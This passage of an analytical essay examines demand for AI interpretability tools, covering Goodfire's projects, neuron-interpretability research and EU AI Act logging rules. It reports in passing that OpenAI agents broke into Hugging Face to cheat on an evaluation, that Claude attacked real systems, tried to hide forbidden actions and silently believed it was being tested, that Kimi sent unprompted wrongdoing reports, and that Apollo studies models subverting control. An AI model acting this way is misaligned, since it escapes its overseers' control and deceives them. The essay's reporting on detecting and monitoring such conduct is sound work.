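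### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is a cheap alternative to steering. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, compared the two on two small models from Google's Gemma family. Prompting was the best method for getting the models to include a chosen concept in their replies, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Simple methods that read activations, including difference-in-means, were best at detecting a concept in a passage. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers, works on interpretability himself, so hostility to the field is unlikely to explain the result.

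Together with the work at Google and Reflection AI, this suggests that most buyers will find reading activations more useful than changing them. It also adds to Goodfire's technical reasons for deprecating Ember.

Steering can still save tokens. A 200-token instruction sent with each of the airline's 1.5 million monthly model calls adds 300 million input tokens. At $3 per million, that costs $900 a month, while steering adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model. But providers often discount text that repeats between calls, and if an engineer needed two days to find a steering strength that didn't damage the agent's knowledge of fares, that work would cost a month or two of the savings. Anyone can also edit a prompt in a minute and check the instructions by reading them.

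Changing the prompt works better than steering even in one of the neatest demonstrations of steering. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. Adding a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer reduced accuracy to 48.1%. Suppressing one internal feature connected with refusing raised it to 93%, still below the 100% the model scores without the added sentence.

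However, the researchers wanted to find the mechanism, which deleting the sentence wouldn't have revealed. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with the refusal feature to turn the model's attention away from the correct option. This is a full mechanistic explanation, supported by a successful intervention, but Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It also concerns a two-option quiz on a model that was already old, which suggests that such explanations are still far from covering an airline's refund conversations.

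### Whether explanations help anyone debug

A correct explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of engineers a faulty application with its traces, giving another group the same material plus a report on the model's internals, and comparing how many faults each group fixed and how long it took. Few such experiments with language models exist, which is surprising given that vendors in this field promise better debugging.

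In 2020, Julius Adebayo, who now runs Guide Labs, and three colleagues published *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, which tested whether people could use saliency maps to identify defective image classifiers. The participants failed to do so and relied mainly on the models' predictions. This shows that people may prefer to look at outputs even when they have another tool. It doesn't show that engineers would ignore a better explanation, because saliency maps are much cruder than a tested mechanism.

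The more recent evidence comes from AI agents that do the debugging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original activation, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

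The researchers then had agents investigate a model that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. This is the best sign so far that internal explanations can improve an investigation. The result probably matters more to Goodfire than a study of human engineers would, because an AI agent does most of the work in its Silico product. But many commercial faults lack the definite cause that a planted fault has.

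Investigators can also find the causes of a model's behavior without looking at its internals. *Why Did My Model Do That?* examines a scenario in which Kimi K2.5 often reports wrongdoing by email, while DeepSeek v3.2 never does. The investigators removed one element of the scenario at a time and counted how often Kimi still sent the report. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect. Kimi's justifications were a poor guide because it gave many motives at once and ethics was not the one it cited most.

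An airline could run the same experiment on a closed model by testing 20 versions of a refund conversation 50 times each. It could then see which part of the conversation triggers the promise and change that part. At the 2.7 cents per request used earlier, the experiment would cost $27, so a $1,000 subscription to Silico would have to give the airline better results to justify its price.

### What explanation can deliver now

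Lindsey's December 2026 account of Anthropic's priorities is a good guide to how well models can currently be explained, because the team has advantages that buyers lack. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such translations. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

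Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the translation tool's training directly rewards a description for being readable or true. A description that helps the second model rebuild the activation could still contain a wrong detail. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. That much checking is feasible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but usually not for an airline handling one passenger's complaint.

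Lindsey also describes growing demand inside Anthropic for investigations of particular incidents, including cases where Claude attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what influenced its decision. Anthropic also has to explain these incidents to the public. A company that only wanted an alarm would have no reason to pay for such explanations. The demand comes from an organisation that trains the model, can change it, and is answerable for it when something goes wrong.

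If a claim published in October 2026 is right, such explanations could become much cheaper to produce. Researchers had long believed that a model's individual neurons were mostly unreadable, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard account, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Goodfire and others therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

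Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field misread the original evidence. In 2019 he helped find the best-known example, an image model that seemed to store part of its representation of a car in neurons that detect dogs. He now says that no later part of the model uses that combination, so it wasn't storing anything. He thinks that what looks like arbitrary packing is mostly ordinary growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

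Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. He warns that his estimate depends on how many weak responses are included and what counts as one job.

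This last point is at the centre of the dispute over the research, which The Information called controversial. A network looks more orderly to someone who counts letters, an abbreviation and a phrase as one job than to someone who counts them as three. I think the importance of this choice depends on the use, though Cammarata thinks little depends on it. A label that covers a neuron's whole family of meanings may be fine for browsing, but an engineer who wants to suppress the neuron needs to know everything else it does.

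The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more useful to a buyer because it tests whether the descriptions predict when neurons fire. Research agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The task was fairly easy, though, because the comparison passages were random text. A judge would need a more exact description to distinguish a passage about Colorado from one about Utah than to distinguish it from random text.

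In a second, harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model slightly worse, and replaced its output with values that a judge had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, and only where the neuron responded strongly. They also found that deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so an investigator may be able to ignore most of the activity in a given reply. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons had several unrelated roles.

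Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, or 3.3 million responses when positive and negative ones are counted separately. Even on the optimistic figures, 2% to 4% of those responses are not understood, which is between 65,000 and 130,000. A company trying to rule out a certain behaviour would have to consider all of them. Finding out why its agent promised 90 days might be easier, since the responsible neurons could well be among the readable ones, as they were in the case of the four drinks.

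If Cammarata is right, the commercial effect would be lower prices, because investigators could skip training an autoencoder for every model and have research agents study the neurons directly. That would benefit Silico, and it may explain part of Sam Altman's interest in the work. But even with a description of each neuron, an engineer would still have to trace how thousands of them combined over a whole conversation, and then find a fix that works better than rewriting the prompt.

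## What buyers of interpretability have used it for

Most public accounts of companies using interpretability describe projects by Goodfire. Rakuten, a consumer business, wanted a cheap detector, while organisations that had trained their own models, including OpenAI and several biology groups, wanted to know what those models had learned. Goodfire wrote most of these accounts, and they rarely show whether or how much the buyer paid.

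### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten has over 44 million monthly users in Japan, and its AI agents rely partly on outside model providers. The company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before those providers received them. It began working with Goodfire in 2024, according to *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story on Goodfire's website.

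Goodfire could not train the filter on customers' real messages, so it used invented ones without knowing whether the filter would also work on real ones. The filter had to handle both English and Japanese. It also had to mark the exact words to remove, because Rakuten wanted to delete the personal details and keep the rest of the message.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a research post that Rakuten staff helped to write, describes a system for detecting personal information in messages. Goodfire used Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar", a small model that reads each message alongside the main model that answers Rakuten's customers. The system uses the sidecar's activations, not the main model's. A sparse autoencoder splits Llama's activations for each token into 32,768 possible features. A classifier then uses the active features to label the token as part of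 a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Goodfire measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of personal details a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Llama scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the personal details, and the classifier that read Llama's activations scored 96%. The classifier was about as accurate as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 used as LLM judges, and it cost roughly a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

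Rakuten cared most about missed personal details, but an F1 score of 96% doesn't show how many a filter misses. A filter could reach that score by catching 96% of personal details and being right in 96% of its flags, or by catching 93% and being right in 99%. Out of a million personal details, the first would miss 40,000 and the second 70,000. A buyer with the same priority should ask for the miss rate separately.

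Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, to do the same job without probes. DeBERTa caught as many personal details as the probe when each method had to mark the exact words, and more when marking half the words was enough. Goodfire concedes that in some contexts a company should choose the fine-tuned model. It argues that probes have an advantage because Rakuten can add more of them later at almost no running cost. For example, Rakuten could train one more small classifier to catch passport numbers without changing the existing ones.

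The project is good evidence that detection using a model's internals can replace an expensive LLM judge. It doesn't show that Rakuten needed those internals, because an ordinary text classifier did at least as well on the original task.

The autoencoder's contribution is also uncertain. It beat plain probes on Rakuten's real messages, which surprised Goodfire because most earlier research had found the opposite. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in the February 2026 Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that she thought the autoencoder had helped because the training data was noisy. She said plain probes had done better in other projects with good data.

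Deng said the filter was checking all of Rakuten's user queries every day, which makes it a working deployment, unlike most interpretability projects. Goodfire calls Rakuten a customer and lists Ember as the service it provided, but gives no price. Goodfire deprecated Ember in the same month as the podcast. That doesn't prove the Rakuten project ended, because anyone can download Llama, and Rakuten could in principle keep its filter running without Ember.

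Rakuten doesn't seem to have required an explanation of the filter's decisions before deploying it. When the filter was already in service, Goodfire wrote that the features behind those decisions looked easy to interpret, but left a proper examination for future work.

### Models of DNA and disease

Deng told Latent Space that some health institutions contacted Goodfire when the company was about three months old, after hearing about it on a podcast. They had trained capable models and wanted to know what the models were doing. Nobody at Goodfire had used such models before. This is a seller's anecdote, but it describes buyers who asked for an explanation without being offered one. Pan and colleagues reported no such request from the 20 agent-building teams they interviewed.

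Some models learn from DNA or other biological data much as a language model learns from text. One is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on DNA. Goodfire found features in Evo 2 that match coding sequences, the stretches of DNA that carry instructions for making proteins. Other features match protein secondary structure, the local shapes into which parts of a protein fold. The work appeared in *Nature*.

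In a rare comment from a Goodfire partner, Arc Institute co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had made it possible to extract new biological concepts from Evo 2 (Dataconomy, 2025). However, the examples Goodfire lists are concepts biologists already knew. Finding them in Evo 2 is a useful check that the model has learned real biology, which researchers need before they can trust an unfamiliar feature, but it is not a new biological discovery.

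Neither Goodfire's summary nor Hsu's comment mentions a fee, and the Arc Institute may have contributed its model instead.

Goodfire's work with the Alzheimer's start-up Prima Mente has a better claim to be a discovery. Prima Mente had trained a model on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes to DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire studied the model's internals and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease). Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

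An explanation of a model is more useful to a laboratory than to an airline, because once researchers know which pattern in the data the model relies on, they may be able to measure it directly, without the model.

Researchers also need to know whether the model has found a sign of disease or a shortcut. Mark Bissell, who works on Goodfire's life-science projects, gave the example of a genomics model that relies on a person's ancestry instead of the relevant biology. Similarly, if the Alzheimer's patients in a dataset were mostly older than the healthy volunteers, a model could score well by detecting age, and a biomarker taken from it would fail to separate patients from healthy people of the same age. Reading the model's internals can suggest such a problem, but researchers still have to test the biomarker on new patients.

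SiliconANGLE's description of Prima Mente as a customer is the best sign of payment in any of the life-science projects.

The Mayo Clinic is the best-known of Goodfire's listed partners and has the fewest public results. In September 2025, Goodfire announced a collaboration with the clinic to reverse-engineer genomics models and find out what biology they had learned. Goodfire's current list of results credits none to the Mayo Clinic, though one might be related. Goodfire used Evo 2 to predict whether and how genetic variants cause disease, and says the predictions were state of the art.

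Hospitals could also want explanations for their own sake. Deng argued that a doctor using a model to predict a rare disease would probably want to know why it reached its answer, and that this need is holding back the use of such models with patients. Hospitals are a plausible source of future demand, but her example was hypothetical.

### Materials, heart scans and robots

Outside biology, Goodfire's partners are harder to identify. Goodfire announced a materials-science partnership with Radical AI in July 2025. Goodfire's list of results includes a project on a diffusion model, which creates a design by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Goodfire used signals from inside the model to guide it and obtained about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties. Goodfire does not say there whether the model was Radical AI's.

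If the 30% gain holds up in the laboratory, a materials company would get 130 usable candidates where it used to get 100. The company would not need to know how the model represents a crystal to benefit. It would be buying better model performance, which it could compare directly with other ways of getting more candidates, such as running the original model for longer.

In two other projects, Goodfire looked for faults and shortcuts in models. It analysed EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, to find out which of its features reflected real anatomy and motion. It also worked with a robotics team and traced their model's unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features".

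In the robotics project, a team had a fault and received an explanation of its internal cause, which sounds like the kind of purchase that would show demand for mechanistic explanation. Goodfire's summary omits the team's name and any measurement of whether the robot became steadier, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the explanation led to a repair or whether more training data would have worked just as well.

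In its own research, Goodfire used interpretability to guide a language model's training and cut the model's hallucinations by 58%, at about one-ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using an LLM judge. This is the company's most impressive figure for a language model and could attract buyers, but it doesn't show that it has attracted any.

### OpenAI's invitation to Goodfire

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire grew out of a widely publicised failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The talks between the two companies, reported by The Information, took place that summer while OpenAI's staff were still looking for the causes. Goodfire was offering to detect this kind of behaviour. Its September study of probes for cheating opens with the break-in, which Goodfire describes as an unusually stark case of reward hacking because the agents were trying to find out how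 to cheat on an evaluation.

That same month, after details of the attack came out, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase. Goodfire calls its part "model forensics".

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

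Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and a comparison with the other groups supports him. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with conclusions for both the company and the public. Goodfire has made a much vaguer promise to publish "learnings and findings", without specifying when they will appear or what they will cover.

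According to OpenAI's general description of access, the groups can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), depending on what an assessment needs. They can also talk to some of the researchers responsible. Checkpoints would be especially useful to Goodfire, because its researchers could compare them to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared.

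Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

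Restrictions like these are a serious problem for an independent inspector, who has to examine things the company would prefer to keep private. They matter less to a contractor helping OpenAI's researchers with a problem both sides have chosen, so Goodfire's work could be quite useful to OpenAI even if the public learns very little from it.

The agreement is the clearest case of a language-model developer asking outsiders to study its models' internals. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it, so the agreement may have been OpenAI's second choice for getting the same expertise. However, the quoted terms do not mention a fee and concern training runs in general, and the work had barely begun by early December. Unless Goodfire gets to examine the model behind the Hugging Face attack, its work will not fill the gap left by METR's investigation, which relied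 on what the agents had written.

### What debugging a training run might look like

A Goodfire study of a public model gives some idea of what OpenAI's researchers might receive. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its Olmo models and their training data, described the study in September 2026.

Goodfire looked at preference training, in which a developer trains a model on many pairs of responses, with the better one in each pair marked. The model learns from all the pairs together, so the developer can't easily tell what any one group of pairs teaches it. Preference training improved the Olmo model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions disguised as fiction.

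Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours preference pairs will strengthen before the developer pays for the full training run. Goodfire used it to trace some of the harm to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes aimed at those pairs to see whether they could reduce the harm and keep the general improvement.

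The method also revealed a change that developers would have been unlikely to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. A developer might pay for this kind of analysis because an ordinary test suite covers only behaviours that someone has thought of in advance.

This explanation identifies the training examples that changed the model's behaviour, so a developer can remove or correct them. It doesn't show how the changed model produces a harmful reply. Researchers would need further experiments on the model's internals to explain that, and the developer might reasonably decide not to pay for them.

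No customer appears to have paid for this study. Goodfire chose Olmo because it could rerun every stage of the model's training, and Ai2 publicized the work to promote its open models. The study shows what Goodfire can offer model developers, but OpenAI's agreement is much better evidence that one of them wants it.

### Who wants an explanation

The table classifies the outside projects by their main purpose, though several have more than one. For example, Prima Mente could use Goodfire's findings to improve its model as well as to learn about Alzheimer's disease.

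| Buyer or partner | Who trained the model that Goodfire opened | Main purpose | Sign of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Meta | Internal detection | Goodfire calls it a customer |
| Arc Institute | Arc Institute | Scientific discovery | None |
| Prima Mente | Prima Mente | Scientific discovery | A news site calls it a customer |
| Mayo Clinic | Not named | Scientific discovery | None |
| Materials project | Not named | Better model performance | None |
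| Robotics team | Not named | Mechanistic explanation, to debug a fault | None |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal detection and mechanistic explanation | None |

In the table, application developers appear only as buyers of detection or better performance, which fits the idea that demand for explanation comes mainly from model developers and scientists. This is weak evidence, though, because Rakuten is the only clear example of an application developer.

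Rakuten was sending messages to outside providers' models and had no access to their internals, so it couldn't have bought an explanation of the models' answers even if it had wanted one. Its purchase therefore doesn't show whether it was interested in explanations.

The scientists' interest in interpretability is real but limited. A researcher looking for an Alzheimer's biomarker has to know which pattern in the data the model uses, but she may not need to know how the model's layers combine that pattern with everything else. She wants to learn about the disease, and the explanation only has to be detailed enough for that.

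Whether a buyer trains its own models may predict demand better than whether it is a scientist or an application developer. The Arc Institute, Prima Mente and OpenAI do different work, but each trained the model it asked Goodfire to study. An organisation that trains its own model can act on a diagnosis by changing the data and retraining, and it has already spent enough on the model to want a return.

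Application developers that fine-tune open-weight models are in a similar position on a smaller scale. Deng said companies often try to customise a model and find that it has picked up noise in their data or hasn't properly learned the task. She had also heard from many people who wanted to fine-tune such models for live products but found it difficult. A large minority of respondents to LangChain's survey fine-tuned models, and some of them may have these problems.

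Rakuten could become the first test of the distinction between the two groups of buyers. In February 2026 Deng said that Goodfire was exploring "very early partnerships" with Rakuten and others to help with training and customisation. If Rakuten went from buying a filter to paying for a diagnosis of its own fine-tuned model, it would be an application developer buying an explanation, and the distinction would look much less clear.

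### The projects nobody writes up

Goodfire chooses which projects to publish and has not published how many it has taken on. Six good results would be an excellent record out of eight projects but a poor one out of sixty. A new buyer can learn from Goodfire's accounts that interpretability sometimes helps, but not how often.

Partners' own statements add only a little. Hsu's comment is one sentence of praise, and OpenAI's announcement describes planned work. Rakuten's staff helped write their company's case study, which makes its technical results more believable, though they too had a reason to want the project to look successful.

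Goodfire has been fairly open about methods that disappointed it. Deng told Latent Space that steering through the company's first API "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning, and that the researchers had to rethink their approach. The company has been less open about clients. Its published projects are all successes or still in progress, and none of its accounts describes a customer that tried interpretability and gave up.

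Some partnerships with no published results may have failed. In February 2026 Goodfire said it had deployed its technology with Microsoft, the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic, but it didn't include Microsoft in its list of results. The project could be confidential or unfinished, or it could have failed. A buyer considering Goodfire would learn more from calling a partner with no published results than from reading another success story.

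Goodfire's selection of published cases includes none in which an ordinary company paid for an explanation of its chatbot's mistake, fixed the cause and saved money. Such a case would open up a market far larger than laboratories and hospitals, so Goodfire would surely have put one on its website if it had one it was free to publish.

Confidentiality is the main reason for doubt. Scientists routinely publish their results, but an airline whose agent had misled passengers would probably insist that Goodfire keep quiet about it. Companies with embarrassing faults therefore probably account for more of the demand for explanations, and science for less, than public accounts suggest. Some of those companies may already have paid Goodfire, but the robotics team is the closest thing to a public example.

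## Record-keeping laws as a source of demand

A company that is legally required to keep records of its AI will pay for tracing even if its engineers never open a trace. Such sales would make voluntary demand look larger than it is. The best-known record-keeping requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, but its logging rules don't apply until December 2027. Those rules have not yet forced any company to buy tools, though some may already be buying them to prepare.

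### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An airline's refund agent is on neither list. The airline has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't require it to log their conversations.

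Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people notice risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as when each use began and ended. It has no such list for credit systems, so their developers have to decide which events are relevant.

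An ordinary trace would cover most of this. *Record-Keeping*, an aai-institute guide for engineers, links the article to logs of each use of a model and to records of training runs and data versions. A company that trains its own model would need those records as well as traces.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures come from confusion over who does what, or from poor oversight. A trace might show that a loan officer approved a recommendation after two seconds, but not whether she knew she was supposed to check it. Even on this stricter view, companies would need better records of what people did but would not need to read activations.

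The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use it. Providers must keep the logs they control, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep theirs for at least six months. Most tracing subscriptions delete data sooner. LangSmith deletes even its longest-kept traces after 180 days, at least one day short of six months.

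A company could close that gap cheaply. Upgrading to Langfuse's Pro plan, for an extra $170 a month, would be more than enough. The company could also copy its traces to ordinary cloud storage. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte, storing six months of traces from the airline's 500,000 monthly requests would cost about $6 a month. Banks may not need a new product, because Article 26 requires them to keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. Tracing vendors therefore have little to gain from the retention rule when a customer already uses traces.

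Article 13 requires providers to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. A provider would write this information mainly from test results, including the system's accuracy and known limits. Studying activations might help the provider describe when the model fails, but the article doesn't require providers to explain the model's internal computations.

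Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model. When a deployer relies on an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

| Duty | Would a trace satisfy it? | Would reading activations help? | Does it require mechanistic explanation? |
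|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Mostly, if it also records what people did | Only as an extra alarm | No |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Yes, if the company keeps it long enough | No | No |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | No, though traces from tests would help | Possibly, to describe the model's limits | No |
| Explaining a decision (Article 86) | Partly | Possibly, to find hidden influences | No |

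### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The logging and information duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for Annex I products now apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank could launch a credit system in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it made no significant design changes. That would be difficult with a closed model, because providers retire old models and replacing one might count as a significant change.

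Read literally, the Act probably doesn't let a refused borrower use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027, though a court could disagree. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act.

### A refused loan

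Suppose a bank in Vienna uses a language model to extract figures from applicants' payslips and bank statements, and a simple formula turns those figures into a score. A €10,000 loan requires 60 points. One applicant scores 56, and the bank refuses her.

| Item | Figure the model extracted | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 40 |
| Monthly income after debt payments | €1,700 | +34 |
| Years in current job | 3 | +6 |
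| Missed payments | 2 | −24 |
| Total | | 56 |

The bank probably couldn't avoid the Act by arguing that the model only prepares figures, because an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The most detailed guidance on what the bank would have to tell the applicant is *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a non-binding manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry. It recommends giving her the main criteria and their weights, her own data, the likely consequences, a rough description of how the system works, and an account of what the AI and the staff each contributed. It says the bank doesn't have to explain the code or the system's functioning in detail.

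The bank can write nearly all of this from the trace and the formula. It can tell the applicant that two missed payments lowered her score by 24 points, and that with only one she would have scored 68 and got the loan. If she says she missed only one payment, an employee can open the trace and find that the model counted a transfer between her own accounts as a missed payment. The bank can then correct the figure and approve the loan without knowing why the model misread the statement.

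In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit decisions*, it could be appropriate to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. A list of the neurons behind a refusal would probably not be enough either, unless someone translated it into terms the customer could use.

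That ruling interpreted the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does. The Austrian manual describes the overlap as unsettled and suggests answering requests under both laws. Lenders therefore already had a legal reason to explain automated refusals, and Article 86 mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person plays a larger part.

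The bank's job is harder if the language model reads the whole application and recommends a refusal itself. The trace would contain the documents, the recommendation, the model's stated reasons and the loan officer's decision, but not how much each fact mattered. The stated reasons might also leave out something important. The bank could find out how much each fact mattered by changing one at a time and rerunning the application. The results below are invented.

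| Version of the application | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 9 |
| Monthly income €200 higher | 40 |
| Different postcode | 45 |

The missed payments clearly matter most. Income may have a small effect, and the difference for postcode could easily be due to chance. At the airline's cost of 2.7 cents per request, all 200 runs would cost $5.40, and the bank could do them with a closed model.

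However, this method tests only the facts that someone thinks of changing. The model might infer the applicant's ethnic origin from the shops she uses and be less likely to recommend the loan as a result. A bank running an open-weight model could use a probe to check for that inference, then suppress the pattern the probe detected and see whether the recommendation changed. Discrimination in lending is illegal regardless of the AI Act, so this is a better legal reason to look inside the model than anything in Article 86. But the bank could first try the cheaper test of replacing the shops' names and running the application again.

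BEUC wants the EU to encourage lenders to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. If the bank refused 20,000 people a year and 1% of them asked why, testing those refusals would cost $1,080, while testing all 20,000 would cost $108,000. Running one Silico experiment on each of the 20,000 would cost $460,000 to $920,000, since subscribers pay $23 to $46 per experiment. If the law makes companies explain more decisions, they will have even more reason to choose the cheaper tests.

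### When regulators could ask for more

The Austrian manual says breaches of Article 86 carry no direct penalty. Failing to tell people that a high-risk system is involved can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lender therefore faces a greater legal risk if it fails to disclose its use of AI than if it explains that use poorly.

The 2026 amendments are stricter for companies under the direct supervision of the EU's AI Office, allowing the office to fine them for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, that supervision covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. The AI Office can also order these companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems".

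The amendments don't define what such an explanation must contain. If officials asked why a chatbot had ignored its instructions, the developer might answer with traces and test results, or it might have to investigate the model's internals. Such requests seem the most likely way for the Act to create demand for mechanistic explanation. They would affect model developers, which have access to the internals and already show the most interest.

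### American banks get less direction

In April 2026 American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says generative and agentic AI are outside the new guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For the models it covers, the guidance discusses testing, monitoring and "conceptual soundness", which seems to give banks a reason to find out how those models work.

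Even where the guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

If the Vienna bank were American, the guidance would cover a scoring formula derived statistically from past loans, but not the language model that read the statements. It also wouldn't cover a system in which the language model itself recommended the refusal, even though that version would be the least transparent. American lending law would still require the bank to give the applicant specific reasons for the refusal. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, so the exclusion may not last.

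American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to work out the risks of AI agents for themselves. It also cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The 2021 total must have been small, but cases like Air Canada's can persuade a company to keep records even when no regulator asks for them.

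### Whether companies buy traces to comply

Tracing became popular well before the Act's logging duties were due. LangSmith opened to testers in July 2023, a year before the Act entered into force, and LangChain listed nine problems the tool would address, none of them legal. By late 2025, nearly all the organisations with agents in production in LangChain's survey had some form of observability, though many were technology companies that probably had no high-risk system to log.

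Some companies may still have been preparing for the law, since they had good reason to expect the duties to take effect in August 2026. The postponement is a rough test of whether that deadline was driving sales, because if it was, tracing companies should have lost value when the EU moved it. Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize 20 days after the EU published the delay, and LangChain raised money at a much higher valuation in November. These deals suggest that Dynatrace and LangChain's investors weren't counting on an August deadline. But Dynatrace had probably been negotiating for months, and a 16-month delay matters little to a buyer who expects the duties to arrive eventually.

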